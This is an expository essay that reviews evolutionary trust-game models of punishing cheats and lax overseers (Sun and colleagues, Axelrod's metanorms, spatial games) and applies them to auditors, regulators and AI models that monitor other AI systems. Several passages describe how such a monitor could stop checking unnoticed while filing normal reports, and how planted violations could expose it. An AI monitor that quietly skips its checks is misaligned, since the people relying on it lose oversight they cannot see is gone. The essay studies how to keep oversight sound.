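# Punishment of lax overseers in evolutionary trust games, and what it implies for the monitors of AI systems

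## The trust game, punishment and the problem of the lax overseer

A monitor of an AI system is a person, an organisation or another AI model that checks how the system behaves and can report or sanction it. Checking takes time and money. A monitor that skimps saves both, and the people who rely on it may believe for a long time that it is still checking. This raises the question of what would motivate anyone to check the monitors.

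Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy more successful behaviours. Researchers in the field have long asked why anybody punishes cheats, since punishing leaves the punisher worse off and somebody else could do it. One proposed answer is that people punish because others will punish them if they do not. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of trust in a hierarchical population with punishing investors*, built that answer into a game between investors and the trustees who handle their money. They found that a population can settle into a state where every investor punishes and no trustee cheats. Whether anything similar holds for those who oversee AI depends on the game's assumptions.

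### The trust game

The trust game comes from an experiment in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers each receive $10. One, the investor, may send any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much to hand back. EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the example of an investor who sends the full $10. The investor then has nothing and the trustee has $40, the original $10 plus the tripled $30. Both double their money if the trustee returns $20, but the investor loses everything if the trustee returns nothing.

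A trustee who cares only about money keeps it all, because the trustee moves last and gains nothing by returning any. An investor who foresees this sends nothing. Each then ends up with $10, although they could have had $40 between them.

Berg and colleagues designed the experiment so that trust was the only reason to invest. The players were anonymous and met once, so they could not build reputations, sign contracts or threaten punishment. Even so, according to EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, $5.16 on average, and five sent everything. Trustees varied more. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors lost about fifty cents. In a later group, who read a summary of these results before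 playing, investors sent an average of $5.36 and gained $1.10.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants, and found that the amount investors send depends partly on details such as whether they face a simulated partner. People are clearly more trusting than the selfish players the theory assumes. But in the original experiment, investors had no means of enforcement and roughly broke even on average, and nearly half the trustees who had something worth keeping kept it.

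Theorists usually simplify the game to two choices for each side. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki, 2018) describes one version in which both players end up with $5 if the investor stays out. If the investor trusts and the trustee proves trustworthy, the investor gets $10 and the trustee $15. If the trustee cheats, the investor gets nothing and the trustee gets $25. Investing therefore beats staying out, on average, only when more than half of all trustees are trustworthy. If players copy whoever does best, trustees imitate the cheats, who earn $25 rather than $15. The trustworthy share then drops below half, and investing stops being worthwhile.

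*To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024) states that evolutionary theory predicts trust will fail in the two-player game unless some further mechanism supports it. Trust also fails in games with many players at once. Abbass and colleagues let players switch between the roles of investor and trustee, and found that investors die out if even a few untrustworthy players are present at the start. In another design, which Lim and Masuda also describe, players keep their roles permanently, and the investors survive but stop investing.

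### Punishment, and who pays for it

Punishment is an obvious candidate for the missing mechanism. Suppose that in the two-choice game a cheated investor can pay $2 to take $12 from the trustee. Cheating now earns the trustee $13 instead of $25. Honesty earns $15, so a trustee who expects to be punished for cheating will return the money. Game theorists use the term "first-order punishment" for paying to reduce a cheater's payoff.

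The difficulty is that an investor whose money is already gone gets none of it back by punishing, and finishes at minus $2 instead of zero. The benefit goes to whoever deals with that trustee next. Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue in *Why People Punish Defectors* that people who punish cheats supply a public good, something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. An investor can therefore free-ride by dealing honestly and enjoying the good behaviour that other people's punishing has produced, without ever paying to punish anyone.

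A player who cooperates but does not punish cheats is a second-order free-rider, or lax overseer. Lax overseers are easy to overlook because they do nothing wrong in the main activity, but they earn more than the players who punish. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes punishing as itself a collective act, open to the same free-riding it was supposed to cure. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, the damage appears only later, as lax overseers gradually displace the punishers and cheating becomes advantageous again once few punishers remain.

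This argument assumes that the punisher gets back less than the punishment costs, which is not always true. *When Punishment Pays* argues that punishing can benefit the punisher in repeated games. With the numbers above, an investor who will meet the same trustee again can spend $2 on punishment today and, if the trustee responds by cooperating, collect $10 instead of nothing in the next round, so there is no dilemma. The problem of the lax overseer arises when most of the gain from deterrence goes to other people, as it does when players rarely meet twice or when the group is large.

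For those cases the proposed remedy is second-order punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who failed to punish a cheat. Henrich and Boyd divide the game into stages. At stage 0 players cooperate or defect, at stage 1 they may punish defectors, and at stage 2 they may punish those who did not punish at stage 1. (In their introduction they call people who punish at stage 2 "third-order" punishers, but the act is the same.) If the punishment for laxity is severe enough, a selfish overseer will punish cheats.

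### How a strategy spreads or dies out

"High enough" depends on how many other people are punishing, and to see how, one needs a rule for the way behaviour changes over time. The usual rule is the replicator dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to papers of 1978 and 1979. In words, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let p be the share of players who follow a strategy, W the payoff it brings them, and A the average payoff in the whole population. From one step to the next,

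new p = p × W / A,

and when the steps are very small this becomes

dp/dt = p × (W − A),

where dp/dt is the speed at which p changes. (The encyclopedia's version also divides by A, which alters the pace but not the direction.) Nobody has to calculate anything for the rule to hold. It follows, for instance, if each player now and then looks at another player picked at random, and switches to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better the other one did.

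Take a population of overseers, some diligent and some lax, with payoffs invented for the purpose. Every overseer gets 10 from living in a place where cheats are kept down. Diligent overseers pay 2 to punish cheats, which leaves them 8, while lax ones keep the full 10. If half are diligent, the average is 9, and after one step the diligent share is 0.5 × 8 / 9, or about 44%. The average has now risen to 9.11, and the next step brings the diligent share down to 39%. It goes on falling towards zero. (In a real population the 10 would shrink too as punishers disappeared, but it would shrink for everyone alike, so the lax would keep their lead.)

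With second-order punishment, diligent overseers give up 1 more to fine the lax, which leaves them with 7. Each lax overseer loses 10 multiplied by the diligent share, because more punishers mean more fines. If half the population is diligent, a lax overseer keeps only 5, the average is 6, and the diligent share rises to 0.5 × 7 / 6, or 58%. One step later it is 70%. But if only a fifth are diligent at the start, each lax overseer loses 2 in fines and keeps 8, while a diligent one keeps 7, so the diligent share shrinks as before.

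| Fine on each lax overseer | Diligent share at start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| 10 × diligent share | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| 10 × diligent share | 20% | 18% | 16% |

With only two strategies the equation takes a simpler form, which Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, derive for their own model: the speed of change is p × (1 − p) × (the payoff of one strategy minus the payoff of the other). In the example with fines the difference in payoffs is 7 − (10 − 10p), so

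dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (10p − 3).

The right-hand side is zero when p is 0, 0.3 or 1, and the population stays at any of these points if nothing disturbs it. Only 0 and 1 are stable states, meaning mixes of strategies to which the population returns after a small disturbance. If everyone is diligent and one player turns lax, that player loses nearly everything in fines, so no one copies them. If everyone is lax, a lone punisher earns 7 while their neighbours earn 10, so no one copies the punisher either. At 0.3 the two strategies earn the same, but any small change in p grows.

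A stable state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population ends up in that state. Here, mixes above 30% are in the diligent state's basin, and mixes below 30% are in the lax state's. The boundary lies where the expected fine equals the cost of diligence, so doubling the fine would move it from 30% to 15%, but no finite fine would remove it. Second-order punishment in this example sustains diligence once it is common but doesn't help a population in which hardly anyone punishes. Imitation makes this worse, because players can't copy a strategy that no one is using.

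The example also leaves out an overseer who punishes cheats but not the lax, and so loses 2 instead of 3. Among fully diligent players, this overseer would do better than the others unless someone also punished the failure to punish the lax.

### Reading the game as AI oversight

In the AI reading of the game, the trustees are deployed AI systems or the developers behind them. The investors are those who rely on these systems and check them: users, auditors, regulators, and the AI models that developers now use to monitor other AI models. An investor may hand over money, data, access to computers or an important decision. A system or developer that abuses what it is given is an untrustworthy trustee, and first-order punishment might be a fine, a public report or a shutdown. A regulator that never reads the files it receives, or an auditor who signs without checking, is a lax overseer. Second-order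 punishment would be a penalty for that lax oversight, such as losing a licence or a contract.

Some researchers already model AI governance with the same mathematics, but assign the roles differently. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who deal repeatedly with developers and pay a small cost each time they check whether a product is safe. Developers can save money by cutting safety, but they risk a penalty. The population ends up in one of three states: users avoid unsafe products, widely adopt unsafe products, or widely adopt safe ones. Users widely adopt safe products only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking costs little enough that they keep doing it at least occasionally. Nobody in this model punishes users for failing to check, and the regulator that imposes the penalty is a fixed part of the rules, so it cannot be lax. Alalawi and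 colleagues instead model regulators as a third population, whose members can enforce the rules or cut corners to save the expense.

So the analogy between investors and overseers of AI needs testing, and it is weak in two respects. One is the monitors' incentives. The investor in a trust game loses personally when a trustee cheats, whereas an auditor collects the same fee whether the system it passed turns out safe or dangerous. Alalawi and colleagues point out that governments may hand enforcement to private audit firms that pursue their own profits. An AI model that serves as a monitor differs even more from an investor. It has no income to lose, and it behaves as it does because of how its developer trained and instructed it, so a "payoff" can affect it only through what the developer chooses to train, keep or replace.

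The other strain is that nobody can fine a lax overseer without knowing that a cheat went unpunished and who let it pass. The arithmetic above assumed this knowledge. In practice, a monitor that found nothing because nothing was wrong may file the same report as one that never looked. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, and one strategy in their model is to check every time until a developer has behaved well for several rounds in a row, and only occasionally after that. An outsider would find it hard to tell a user who checks less for this reason from one who is merely saving effort. Alalawi and colleagues find that if nobody can tell diligent regulators from those that cut corners, their model never reaches the state in which developers build safe systems and users trust them, however severe the punishment for developers who break the rules.

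## Trust-game models in which lax investors are punished

Most many-player models of trust build on the game that Abbass and colleagues introduced. Members of a large population are investors, trustworthy trustees or untrustworthy trustees, and they meet in random groups. Each investor pays in one unit, and the trustees share the money equally. A trustworthy trustee returns R_T times their share to the investors and keeps an equal amount. An untrustworthy trustee returns nothing and keeps R_U times their share. R_U is larger than R_T, so a trustee gains by cheating, but smaller than twice R_T, so cheating reduces the group's total payoff.

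An untrustworthy trustee therefore earns more than a trustworthy one in the same group whenever anyone invests, so the ratio of cheats to trustworthy trustees rises until investment stops. When R_T is 6, investors lose money once fewer than one trustee in six is trustworthy, so a few cheats at the start are enough to wipe out the investors. In a population that began with almost nothing but investors, trustworthy trustees multiplied at first, because a few of them were sharing a great deal of money, but then cheats overtook them. Some trustworthy trustees survived because both kinds of trustee earned nothing once investment stopped. With no cheats and R_T at 6, the population settled at about 45% investors and 55% trustworthy trustees.

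Wang (2023), in *Evolution of trust in structured populations*, asked whether investors can survive if players deal only with a fixed set of neighbours. In a two-player version of the game, the arrival of cheats still drives investors extinct.

### Rewards and fines for trustees only

Fang and Chen (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of trust in the N-player trust game*, gave investors a way to respond. Each investor puts a fixed fraction of the money that comes back into a budget. Part of the budget rewards trustworthy trustees, and the rest pays for fines on cheats. The result depends on the temptation to cheat, r, which is the extra that a cheat earns as a fraction of what an honest trustee earns:

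r = (R_U − R_T) / R_T.

Fang and Chen proved that a mix of investors and trustworthy trustees is stable if the fraction of returned money that goes to rewards exceeds r, the proportion by which cheats out-earn honest trustees, provided that investors still profit after contributing. For example, if cheats earn a third more than honest trustees, slightly over a third of investors' returns is enough to fund the rewards. Fines can also stabilize this mix in large groups, because the whole punishment budget falls on a single cheat among honest trustees.

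The basin of attraction of this state grows as investors contribute more and as they shift the budget from fines to rewards. Fang and Chen concluded that rewards promote trust better than punishment does. Liu, Wang and colleagues object in *Evolution of trust in the N-player trust game with transformation incentive mechanism* that such studies overlook the environment in which people play, and so leave open when each incentive works best.

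In Fang and Chen's model, a population made up entirely of cheats is stable. Investors fund rewards and punishments from the money trustees return, so they have no budget when no trustee returns anything. The model also has no lax overseers, because every investor contributes to the budget automatically. Fang and Chen worked out how well incentives perform once they are funded, but not why anyone would fund them.

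### A fine for investors who do not punish

Sun, Chen and colleagues made the contribution optional. They also fixed the two roles, so that a constant fraction α of the population are investors, the rest are trustees, and players copy only others in their own role. In each round, N randomly chosen players form a group, and every investor in it invests one unit.

Afterwards, a punishing investor (P) spends an amount λ, the punishment intensity, on fining the cheats in the group, and another λ on fining the investors who do not punish. An investor who punishes nobody, whom Sun and colleagues call "normal" (M), is a lax overseer in the sense used so far. Trustees are either trustworthy (T) or untrustworthy (U).

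If a group contains several cheats, they split the fines equally, and so do several lax investors. Write n_P, n_M, n_T and n_U for the number of each type in the group, I for the number of investors and K for the number of trustees. The payoffs are then:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Punishing investor (P) | R_T × n_T / K − 1, less λ if the group contains a cheat, less another λ if it contains a lax investor |
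| Lax investor (M) | R_T × n_T / K − 1 − λ × n_P / n_M |
| Trustworthy trustee (T) | R_T × I / K |
| Untrustworthy trustee (U) | R_U × I / K − λ × n_P / n_U |

Take a group of ten with four investors and six trustees, one of whom cheats. Let R_T be 2 and r be 0.05, so that R_U is 2.1, and let λ be 0.05. How everyone fares depends on how many of the four investors punish:

| Payoff to each | Three punish, one is lax | One punishes, three are lax |
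|---|---|---|
| Punishing investor | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Lax investor | 0.517 | 0.650 |
| Trustworthy trustee | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Untrustworthy trustee | 1.250 | 1.350 |

With three punishers in the group, a trustee who cheats does worse than an honest one, and a lax investor does worse than a punisher. With only one punisher, both comparisons are reversed. A punisher spends the same amount in either group, but the single lax investor in the first group bears the fines of three punishers, while the three lax investors in the second split the fine of one.

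### The six cases

Sun and colleagues averaged these payoffs over all possible groups and applied the replicator dynamics to investors and trustees separately. They looked for conditions that would stabilize P+T, the state in which every investor punishes and every trustee is trustworthy.

Suppose that one trustee in that state starts to cheat. On average the cheat gains

α × r × R_T × (1 − α^(N−1)) / (1 − α).

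Every punisher in the group fines this one player, so the cheat loses λ × α × (N − 1) on average. Cheating stops paying when the loss is larger than the gain, which means when λ is larger than

L = r × R_T × (1 − α^(N−1)) / ((N − 1) × (1 − α)).

An investor who turns lax in the P+T state also loses, however small λ is, because everyone else fines them and the punishers have almost nothing else to spend money on. P+T therefore needs only λ > L to be stable. L shrinks as groups get larger, because there are then more punishers to fine the single cheat.

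Deterrence is harder when all the trustees already cheat, because the fines are spread over all of them. Even if every investor punishes, a trustee gains by becoming honest only if λ exceeds r × R_T. If λ is between L and r × R_T, punishers can keep a population of trustees honest but cannot reform one that already cheats.

Whether an investor gains by turning lax also depends on how common investors are. Suppose again that every investor punishes and every trustee cheats. An investor who turns lax saves λ, the cost of punishing cheats, but loses λ in fines for each punisher in the group. Turning lax therefore lowers the investor's payoff if they meet, on average, more than about one other investor per group. The exact threshold for α, the share of investors, solves (N − 1)α − (N − 2)α^(N−1) = 1 and is about 11% in groups of ten.

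These thresholds produce six cases, each with its own list of stable states:

| Punishment intensity | Investor share below the critical value | Investor share above the critical value |
|---|---|---|
| λ below L | M+U | M+U, P+U |
| λ between L and r × R_T | M+U, P+T | M+U, P+U, P+T |
| λ above r × R_T | M+U, P+T | M+U, P+T |

M+U, the state in which no investor punishes and every trustee cheats, is stable in all six. A lone punisher there spends 2λ in a typical round and changes nothing, so no one copies them.

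For example, let N be 10, α be 0.1, R_T be 2 and r be 0.05. Then α^(N−1) is one billionth and can be ignored, so L is 0.1 / (9 × 0.9), or about 0.0123. If λ is 0.01, punishment is too weak and the population ends in M+U wherever it starts. If λ is 0.05 or 0.2, P+T is stable as well, and the outcome depends on the starting point. When investors make up a fifth of the population instead of a tenth, P+U also becomes stable for any λ below 0.1.

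In the P+U state, all the investors punish because the others would fine them if they stopped, yet all the trustees go on cheating because the fines are smaller than the gains. Second-order punishment keeps the investors punishing whether or not it reduces cheating. Regulators could end up in the same position, all inspecting, issuing penalties and censuring peers who slacken, while the penalties remain too small to change what developers do and a count of inspections fails to reveal the problem.

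Sun and colleagues describe P+T as a "stable coexistence state", in which the two roles, investors and trustees, coexist. They proved that every mix of strategies within a role is unstable, so each role ends up with a single strategy, and strict and lax investors do not coexist in any stable state of this model.

### How many punishers it takes

Sun and colleagues' payoffs can be used to work out what would happen if punishers fined only the cheats, a comparison they did not make. Without the fine on lax investors, a punisher earns the same as a lax investor in a group with no cheats, and λ less in a group with at least one. Punishers can therefore never earn more than lax investors. While all trustees are honest, the two kinds of investor earn the same, and their shares of any finite population drift at random.

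Trustees stay honest during this drift only while enough punishers remain. Let s be the share of investors who punish. A lone cheat's expected fine is now λ × α × s × (N − 1), and setting it against the gain from cheating gives the condition

s > L / λ.

In the worked example with λ at 0.05, this threshold is 0.0123 / 0.05, or about 25% of investors. (With λ at 0.2 it is about 6%.) If the punishers drift below a quarter of the investors, cheating becomes profitable. The cheats who then appear also make punishing expensive, so the remaining punishers dwindle.

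Suppose lax investors are fined again and all trustees are trustworthy. In any group that contains both kinds of investor, each punisher spends λ, and the lax investors together lose exactly what the punishers together spend. Each lax investor therefore loses more than each punisher only if punishers outnumber lax investors in the group. Averaged over all groups, the punishers' advantage has the same sign as 2s − 1, so punishers out-earn lax investors only when s, their share of all investors, is more than half. Sun and colleagues give this boundary as the solution of a long equation in α and N, but the equation reduces to s = 1/2 for every group size, investor share and punishment intensity.

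The figure of one half comes from the assumption that one unit of spending takes one unit from the target. If each unit spent removes k units instead, the punishers need a share of more than

1 / (1 + k).

The boundary is a quarter when k is 3 and a seventh when k is 6 (an investor who pays $2 to take $12 from a cheat has a k of 6). Raising λ does not move the boundary, because it raises the punishers' costs and the fines in the same proportion. In the earlier example of diligent and lax overseers, doubling the fine halved the boundary only because the diligent overseers paid no more to impose the larger fine.

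Where some trustees cheat, punishers need more than a bare majority, because they also lose payoff by punishing the cheats. In groups of ten with a fifth of the population investing, the same payoffs imply that when all trustees cheat, punishers' share of investors grows only if it is already about 82%. With a tenth of the population investing, their share shrinks, whatever its size, once more than about a quarter of trustees cheat.

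These calculations imply that fining the lax can backfire. Suppose that λ is 0.05, every trustee is honest and 40% of investors punish. If the punishers leave lax investors alone, their share stays the same, apart from drift, and is large enough to deter cheating. If they fine the lax, each punisher loses more on average than each lax investor, and other investors start to copy the lax. Once the punishers' share falls below a quarter, trustees begin to cheat. Fining the lax protects punishers when they are a majority but speeds up their decline when they are a minority. So a few demanding auditors in a lenient profession may do better to concentrate on the systems they audit, unless they would lose only a small fraction of what a sanctioned colleague loses.

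### What enlarges the basin of attraction

M+U is always stable, so the condition λ > L makes P+T possible but does not guarantee it. A population's chance of reaching P+T depends on the size of P+T's basin of attraction, which Sun and colleagues calculated numerically.

They first varied the share of investors, with N at 7, R_T at 3 and r at 0.05. When punishment was strong, with λ at 0.5, the basin grew steadily as the share of investors rose. When λ was 0.14, the basin grew and then shrank, so an intermediate share was best. The six cases suggest two reasons for this. The product r × R_T is 0.15, just above the weaker λ, so P+U becomes stable once investors exceed about a sixth of the population, and some starting points then lead to it. L also rises towards 0.15 as the share of investors approaches 100%, and it passes 0.14 at a share of about 97%, beyond which P+T is no longer stable.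 A λ of 0.5 is too high for either effect to occur.

They then varied λ, with N at 20, α at 0.1, R_T at 2 and r at 0.5. The basin grew almost in proportion to λ at first, then levelled off. This fits the fixed boundary between punishers and lax investors. When λ is very large, the gain from cheating is negligible compared with the fines, and all the remaining costs and fines rise in proportion to λ. Strengthening punishment further then makes the population move faster along the same path to the same end state.

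The model therefore gives designers of penalties a reason to make them large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, but little reason to go much further. Beyond that point, reducing the payoff that punishers give up to impose a sanction should help more than making the sanction harsher, because a higher k lowers the share of punishers needed and a higher λ does not.

### What punishers are assumed to know

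In this model, punishers recognise every lax investor and fine them even in groups where no trustee has cheated. They are in effect punishing a known disposition to be lenient, and need not wait for an investor to let a cheat go unpunished.

P+T is stable only if punishers can fine lax investors without first seeing them let a cheat go. If punishers had to see this first, lax investors in a population of honest trustees would pay no fines, because there would be no cheats to let go, and they would earn as much as punishers. The shares of the two would then drift, as they do without any fine on laxity, and only the occasional cheat would expose the lax investors and push their share back down. An AI monitor that has stopped checking is in a similar position for as long as the systems it watches behave well.

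The model, like the earlier example of diligent and lax overseers, has no players who punish cheats but not the lax. It also has no overseers who profit from lenience, because every investor loses money when a trustee cheats.

Sun and colleagues mention some further simplifications. Punishers spend equal budgets on cheats and on lax investors, although a real population might well treat the two differently. Groups form at random and dissolve after each round. The researchers also note that they had not tested the model against experiments or field data.

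### Investors who can refuse

All investors in Sun and colleagues' model must invest, as in Abbass and colleagues' game. In the M+U state they hand over their whole stake round after round and get nothing back. Lim and Masuda (2023) object in *To Trust or Not to Trust* that a game without the option to refuse cannot be used to study trust. They suggest calling it a "trustworthiness game" because only the trustees' choices determine the payoffs.

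Adding a right to refuse would probably leave P+T intact, because investors there earn R_T − 1 on each unit, which is more than the zero they would get by staying out. In M+U and P+U, investors would do better by staying out, so they would leave and the population would end up with no trust. It is harder to say how refusal would change the basin of attraction of P+T.

In Lim and Masuda's model, investors either invest or stay out, trustees either honour the investment or keep it, and players copy only others in the same role. An institution collects a fee from every player and pays rewards to trustworthy trustees, to those who invest, or to both, but the model includes no punishment.

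Without rewards, investors stop investing. When trustworthy trustees are rewarded, the outcome depends on whether the reward covers what they give up by being honest. In an example with five investors and five trustees per group, an honest trustee earns 60% of what a cheat would. If returns are proportional to the amount invested, the threshold reward is 0.4 of an investor's stake. Above this threshold, the population moves to full investment and full honesty from any mixed starting point, while below it trust rises and falls in cycles. At half the threshold, the cycles run around a point where 50% of investors invest and 62.5% of trustees are honest.

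If the institution pays people more than their stake for investing, and pays trustees less than the threshold, everyone invests and every trustee cheats. Smaller payments to investors still lower the population's average payoff, because the institution has running costs and must collect more in fees than it pays out. If the value of an investment does not rise more than proportionally with the number of investors, the best policy is to pay trustees just over the threshold and investors nothing when running costs are low enough, and otherwise to pay nobody, even though trust then fails. With fees of 1.50 for every 1.00 paid out, for example, rewards are worthwhile only if an honest trustee earns more than a fifth of what a cheat earns.

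Above Lim and Masuda's threshold, there is no bad stable state and no majority has to form first, unlike in Sun and colleagues' model. The results differ because the enforcers differ. Sun and colleagues' punishing investors give up when punishing leaves them poorer than their neighbours, whereas Lim and Masuda's institution keeps paying however few people behave well, and no player can withhold the fee. Lim and Masuda therefore exclude lax overseers by assumption. They also assume that the institution can tell which individual trustees were honest, and acknowledge that this may be difficult when people interact in groups.

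A government that could guarantee such an institution would have less need for second-order punishment among overseers. Its ability to do so depends on the institution's staff and budget, which the model takes as given.

### Trust games among neighbours

Random groups describe many kinds of oversight poorly, since an auditor may deal with the same few clients for years. Spatial models replace random meetings with a fixed network of neighbours, where trust sometimes survives without any punishment.

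In the 2024 model by Lim and Masuda, every player alternates between investing and acting as trustee, and copies whoever does best across the two roles. Trust never evolves when groups form at random, regardless of how the returns on investment scale with the number of investors. Trust can evolve on networks, but a pattern of returns that helps on one network may not help on another. Players with many connections strongly influence the outcome.

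Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, kept the roles separate and placed investors and trustees alternately on a grid, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Each player deals with the four adjacent players, who have the opposite role, and copies from the four diagonal ones, who have the same role. An investment triples in value, and an honest trustee returns a set fraction of the tripled amount.

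Trust survived only when honest trustees returned a moderate fraction of what they received. At 20%, investors got back less than they had put in and stopped investing. At 60%, honest trustees kept so little that cheats displaced them. At 40%, investors and honest trustees formed clusters that could spread. An honest trustee beside willing investors earns a decent income even after returning 40%, while a cheat surrounded by people who refuse to invest earns nothing. Trustees at the edge of a cluster therefore copy the honest ones, and nearby investors start investing when they see that it is profitable. This cannot happen in random groups, because cheats have the same access to willing investors as everyone else.

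Free-riding among overseers returns when investors on such a grid can pay to reward good behaviour. *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets investors spend an extra amount to reward trustees who return the money. A plain investor, who offers no reward, always earns more than one who does if both face the same trustees. Plain investors are the counterpart of Sun and colleagues' lax investors, with rewards in place of fines, and nobody in this model sanctions them.

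Zhang and colleagues simulated 90,000 players. In one set of runs, honest trustees returned 60% of the tripled investment, or 1.8 units, and offering a reward cost an investor 0.1 units. When the reward was 2 units, just enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty, every investor ended up offering it. When the reward was 6 units, everyone still invested, but many had stopped offering rewards, and only about 63% of trustees were honest. With even larger rewards, some investors stopped investing. Generous rewards made trustees so reliable that investors who offered no reward did well and became more common. Trustees surrounded by these investors then had no reason to stay honest, and trust declined.

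Unexpectedly, when trustees returned half of the tripled money, the best outcome, in which every investor rewards and every trustee is honest, occurred when rewards cost nearly as much as investors could afford, rather than when they were cheapest. According to Zhang and colleagues, a high cost makes some investors abandon rewards quickly, and the trustees around them soon start cheating. Those investors then stop investing, which leaves the cheats nearby with no income. Clusters where investors still pay for rewards do better and spread into the areas where investment stopped.

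On a grid, an investor who leaves the expense to others eventually suffers for it, because that investor's own trustees turn dishonest. This loss partly substitutes for a fine on laxity. The effect disappears when players meet at random, and Zhang and colleagues showed that trust then collapses even if rewards are available. By this logic, an overseer who deals with the same few systems for a long time, and bears the damage when they fail, needs less watching than one who signs off a system and never deals with it again. None of these spatial models includes investors who fine lax investors, and it is unknown whether fixed neighbours would reduce the majority that such punishers need.

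## Why punishing lax enforcers raises the same problem again

The model by Sun and colleagues leaves out investors who fine cheats but ignore lax investors, called half-punishers here. An auditor who reports every faulty system but never reports a colleague for passing one is a half-punisher.

Suppose that full punishers, who fine both, leave half-punishers alone, since half-punishers do fine cheats. The two kinds then earn the same, except that a full punisher spends an extra λ on fines when the group contains a lax investor. In a group of four investors and six trustees, with R_T at 2 and λ at 0.05, they earn:

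| What the group contains | Full punisher | Half-punisher |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat, no lax investor | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One cheat, no lax investor | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| No cheat, one lax investor | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| One cheat, one lax investor | 0.567 | 0.617 |

Half-punishers never earn less than full punishers, and they earn more whenever a lax investor is present. They can therefore drift into a population of full punishers while everyone behaves, and their share grows relative to full punishers each time lax investors appear.

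The replicator dynamics show how quickly this happens. Suppose 60% of investors are full punishers, 30% are half-punishers and 10% are lax, and every trustee is honest. The fines drive out the lax investors, leaving 62.5% full punishers and 37.5% half-punishers, so the ratio of full punishers to half-punishers falls from 2 to 1.67. It falls again each time another 10% of investors turn lax. After nine such waves, full punishers make up less than 4% of investors, and during the tenth they die out before the lax investors do.

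Only half-punishers and lax investors remain, and nobody fines the lax investors. Half-punishers earn less than lax investors whenever a trustee cheats, which is the original problem. Fining half-punishers would protect the full punishers, but investors who paid to do so would earn less than those who fined only cheats and lax investors. Each new layer of punishment lets investors save money by skipping that layer. Henrich and Boyd make this objection to higher-order punishment in general.

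### Axelrod's metanorms

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the punishment of lax players in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). His 20 players each have two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each set to one of eight values from 0 to 1. Every player gets one chance to cheat per round. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. For each chance, the computer picks a random probability that any given player will see the cheating, and the player cheats if their boldness exceeds that probability. Vengefulness is the probability that a player who sees the cheating punishes it. Punishment takes 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the cheat. After four rounds, players who did much better than average leave two copies of themselves, players who did much worse leave none, and mutation alters a few traits.

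Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) reports that two runs ended with rampant cheating and almost no punishment, and the other three with little cheating. Axelrod concluded that punishing cheats was not enough and added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. Anyone who saw a player ignore a cheat could now take 9 points from that player, again by giving up 2 of their own. With the metanorm, all five runs ended with high vengefulness and little cheating.

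Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which the computers of 1986 could not have done. Without the metanorm, cheating took over in almost every run, as Axelrod had expected. With it, almost all runs matched his results after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed over longer periods.

It collapsed because it had worked so well that players had very little boldness left. Such players cheat only when hardly anyone is likely to see them. The model uses the same low probability for whether others will notice a witness who does nothing, so the witness risks little. When everyone is fully vengeful, a witness who does nothing expects to lose 108 points times the prevailing boldness, because each of 18 possible onlookers can take 9 points and notices with an average probability of two-thirds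 of the boldness. A witness who punishes loses 2 points, so doing nothing becomes the smaller loss once boldness falls below about 2%.

In many runs, cheating stopped for a while. All players then earned the same however vengeful they were, so vengefulness drifted at random. If it was low when the next cheats appeared, cheating spread. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, describe the same drift among people who punish one another directly, and observe that cooperation may last longer if a few cheats remain.

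Galan and Izquierdo tested this explanation by raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10. The norm then held in almost all runs. Players cheated slightly more often and in riskier conditions, so others noticed and punished the witnesses who did nothing. Someone who oversees monitors could get the same effect without real harm by planting violations and checking which monitors report them.

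The metanorm also depended on extreme penalties. A player could gain at most 3 points a round by cheating, but could lose up to 171 for cheating and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost in punishing lax players to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller penalties more realistic, since people who criticize a latecomer seldom criticize colleagues who kept quiet.

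In Axelrod's model, a single trait governs both kinds of punishment, so a player who readily punishes cheats must also readily punish the lax. Sobkowicz gave each kind its own trait. In networks that connected every player to every other, willingness to punish the lax fell to zero in all simulations, as the regress argument predicts.

Players nevertheless went on punishing cheats if the penalty for laxity exceeded the cost of vigilance. Mutation occasionally produced a player who punished the lax, and one such player could reach the whole population. One enforcer with enough reach may therefore make an endless series of punishers unnecessary, but something other than the enforcer's own payoff has to keep that enforcer in place, as random mutation does in Sobkowicz's model.

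### Making the higher layers cheap

One response to the regress is a rule that people must punish anyone who cheats, anyone who fails to punish a cheater, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd trace this idea to Boyd and Richerson (1992), among others. They accept the logic but say it "seems like a mathematical trick", and doubt that people punish others so many steps removed from the original cheating.

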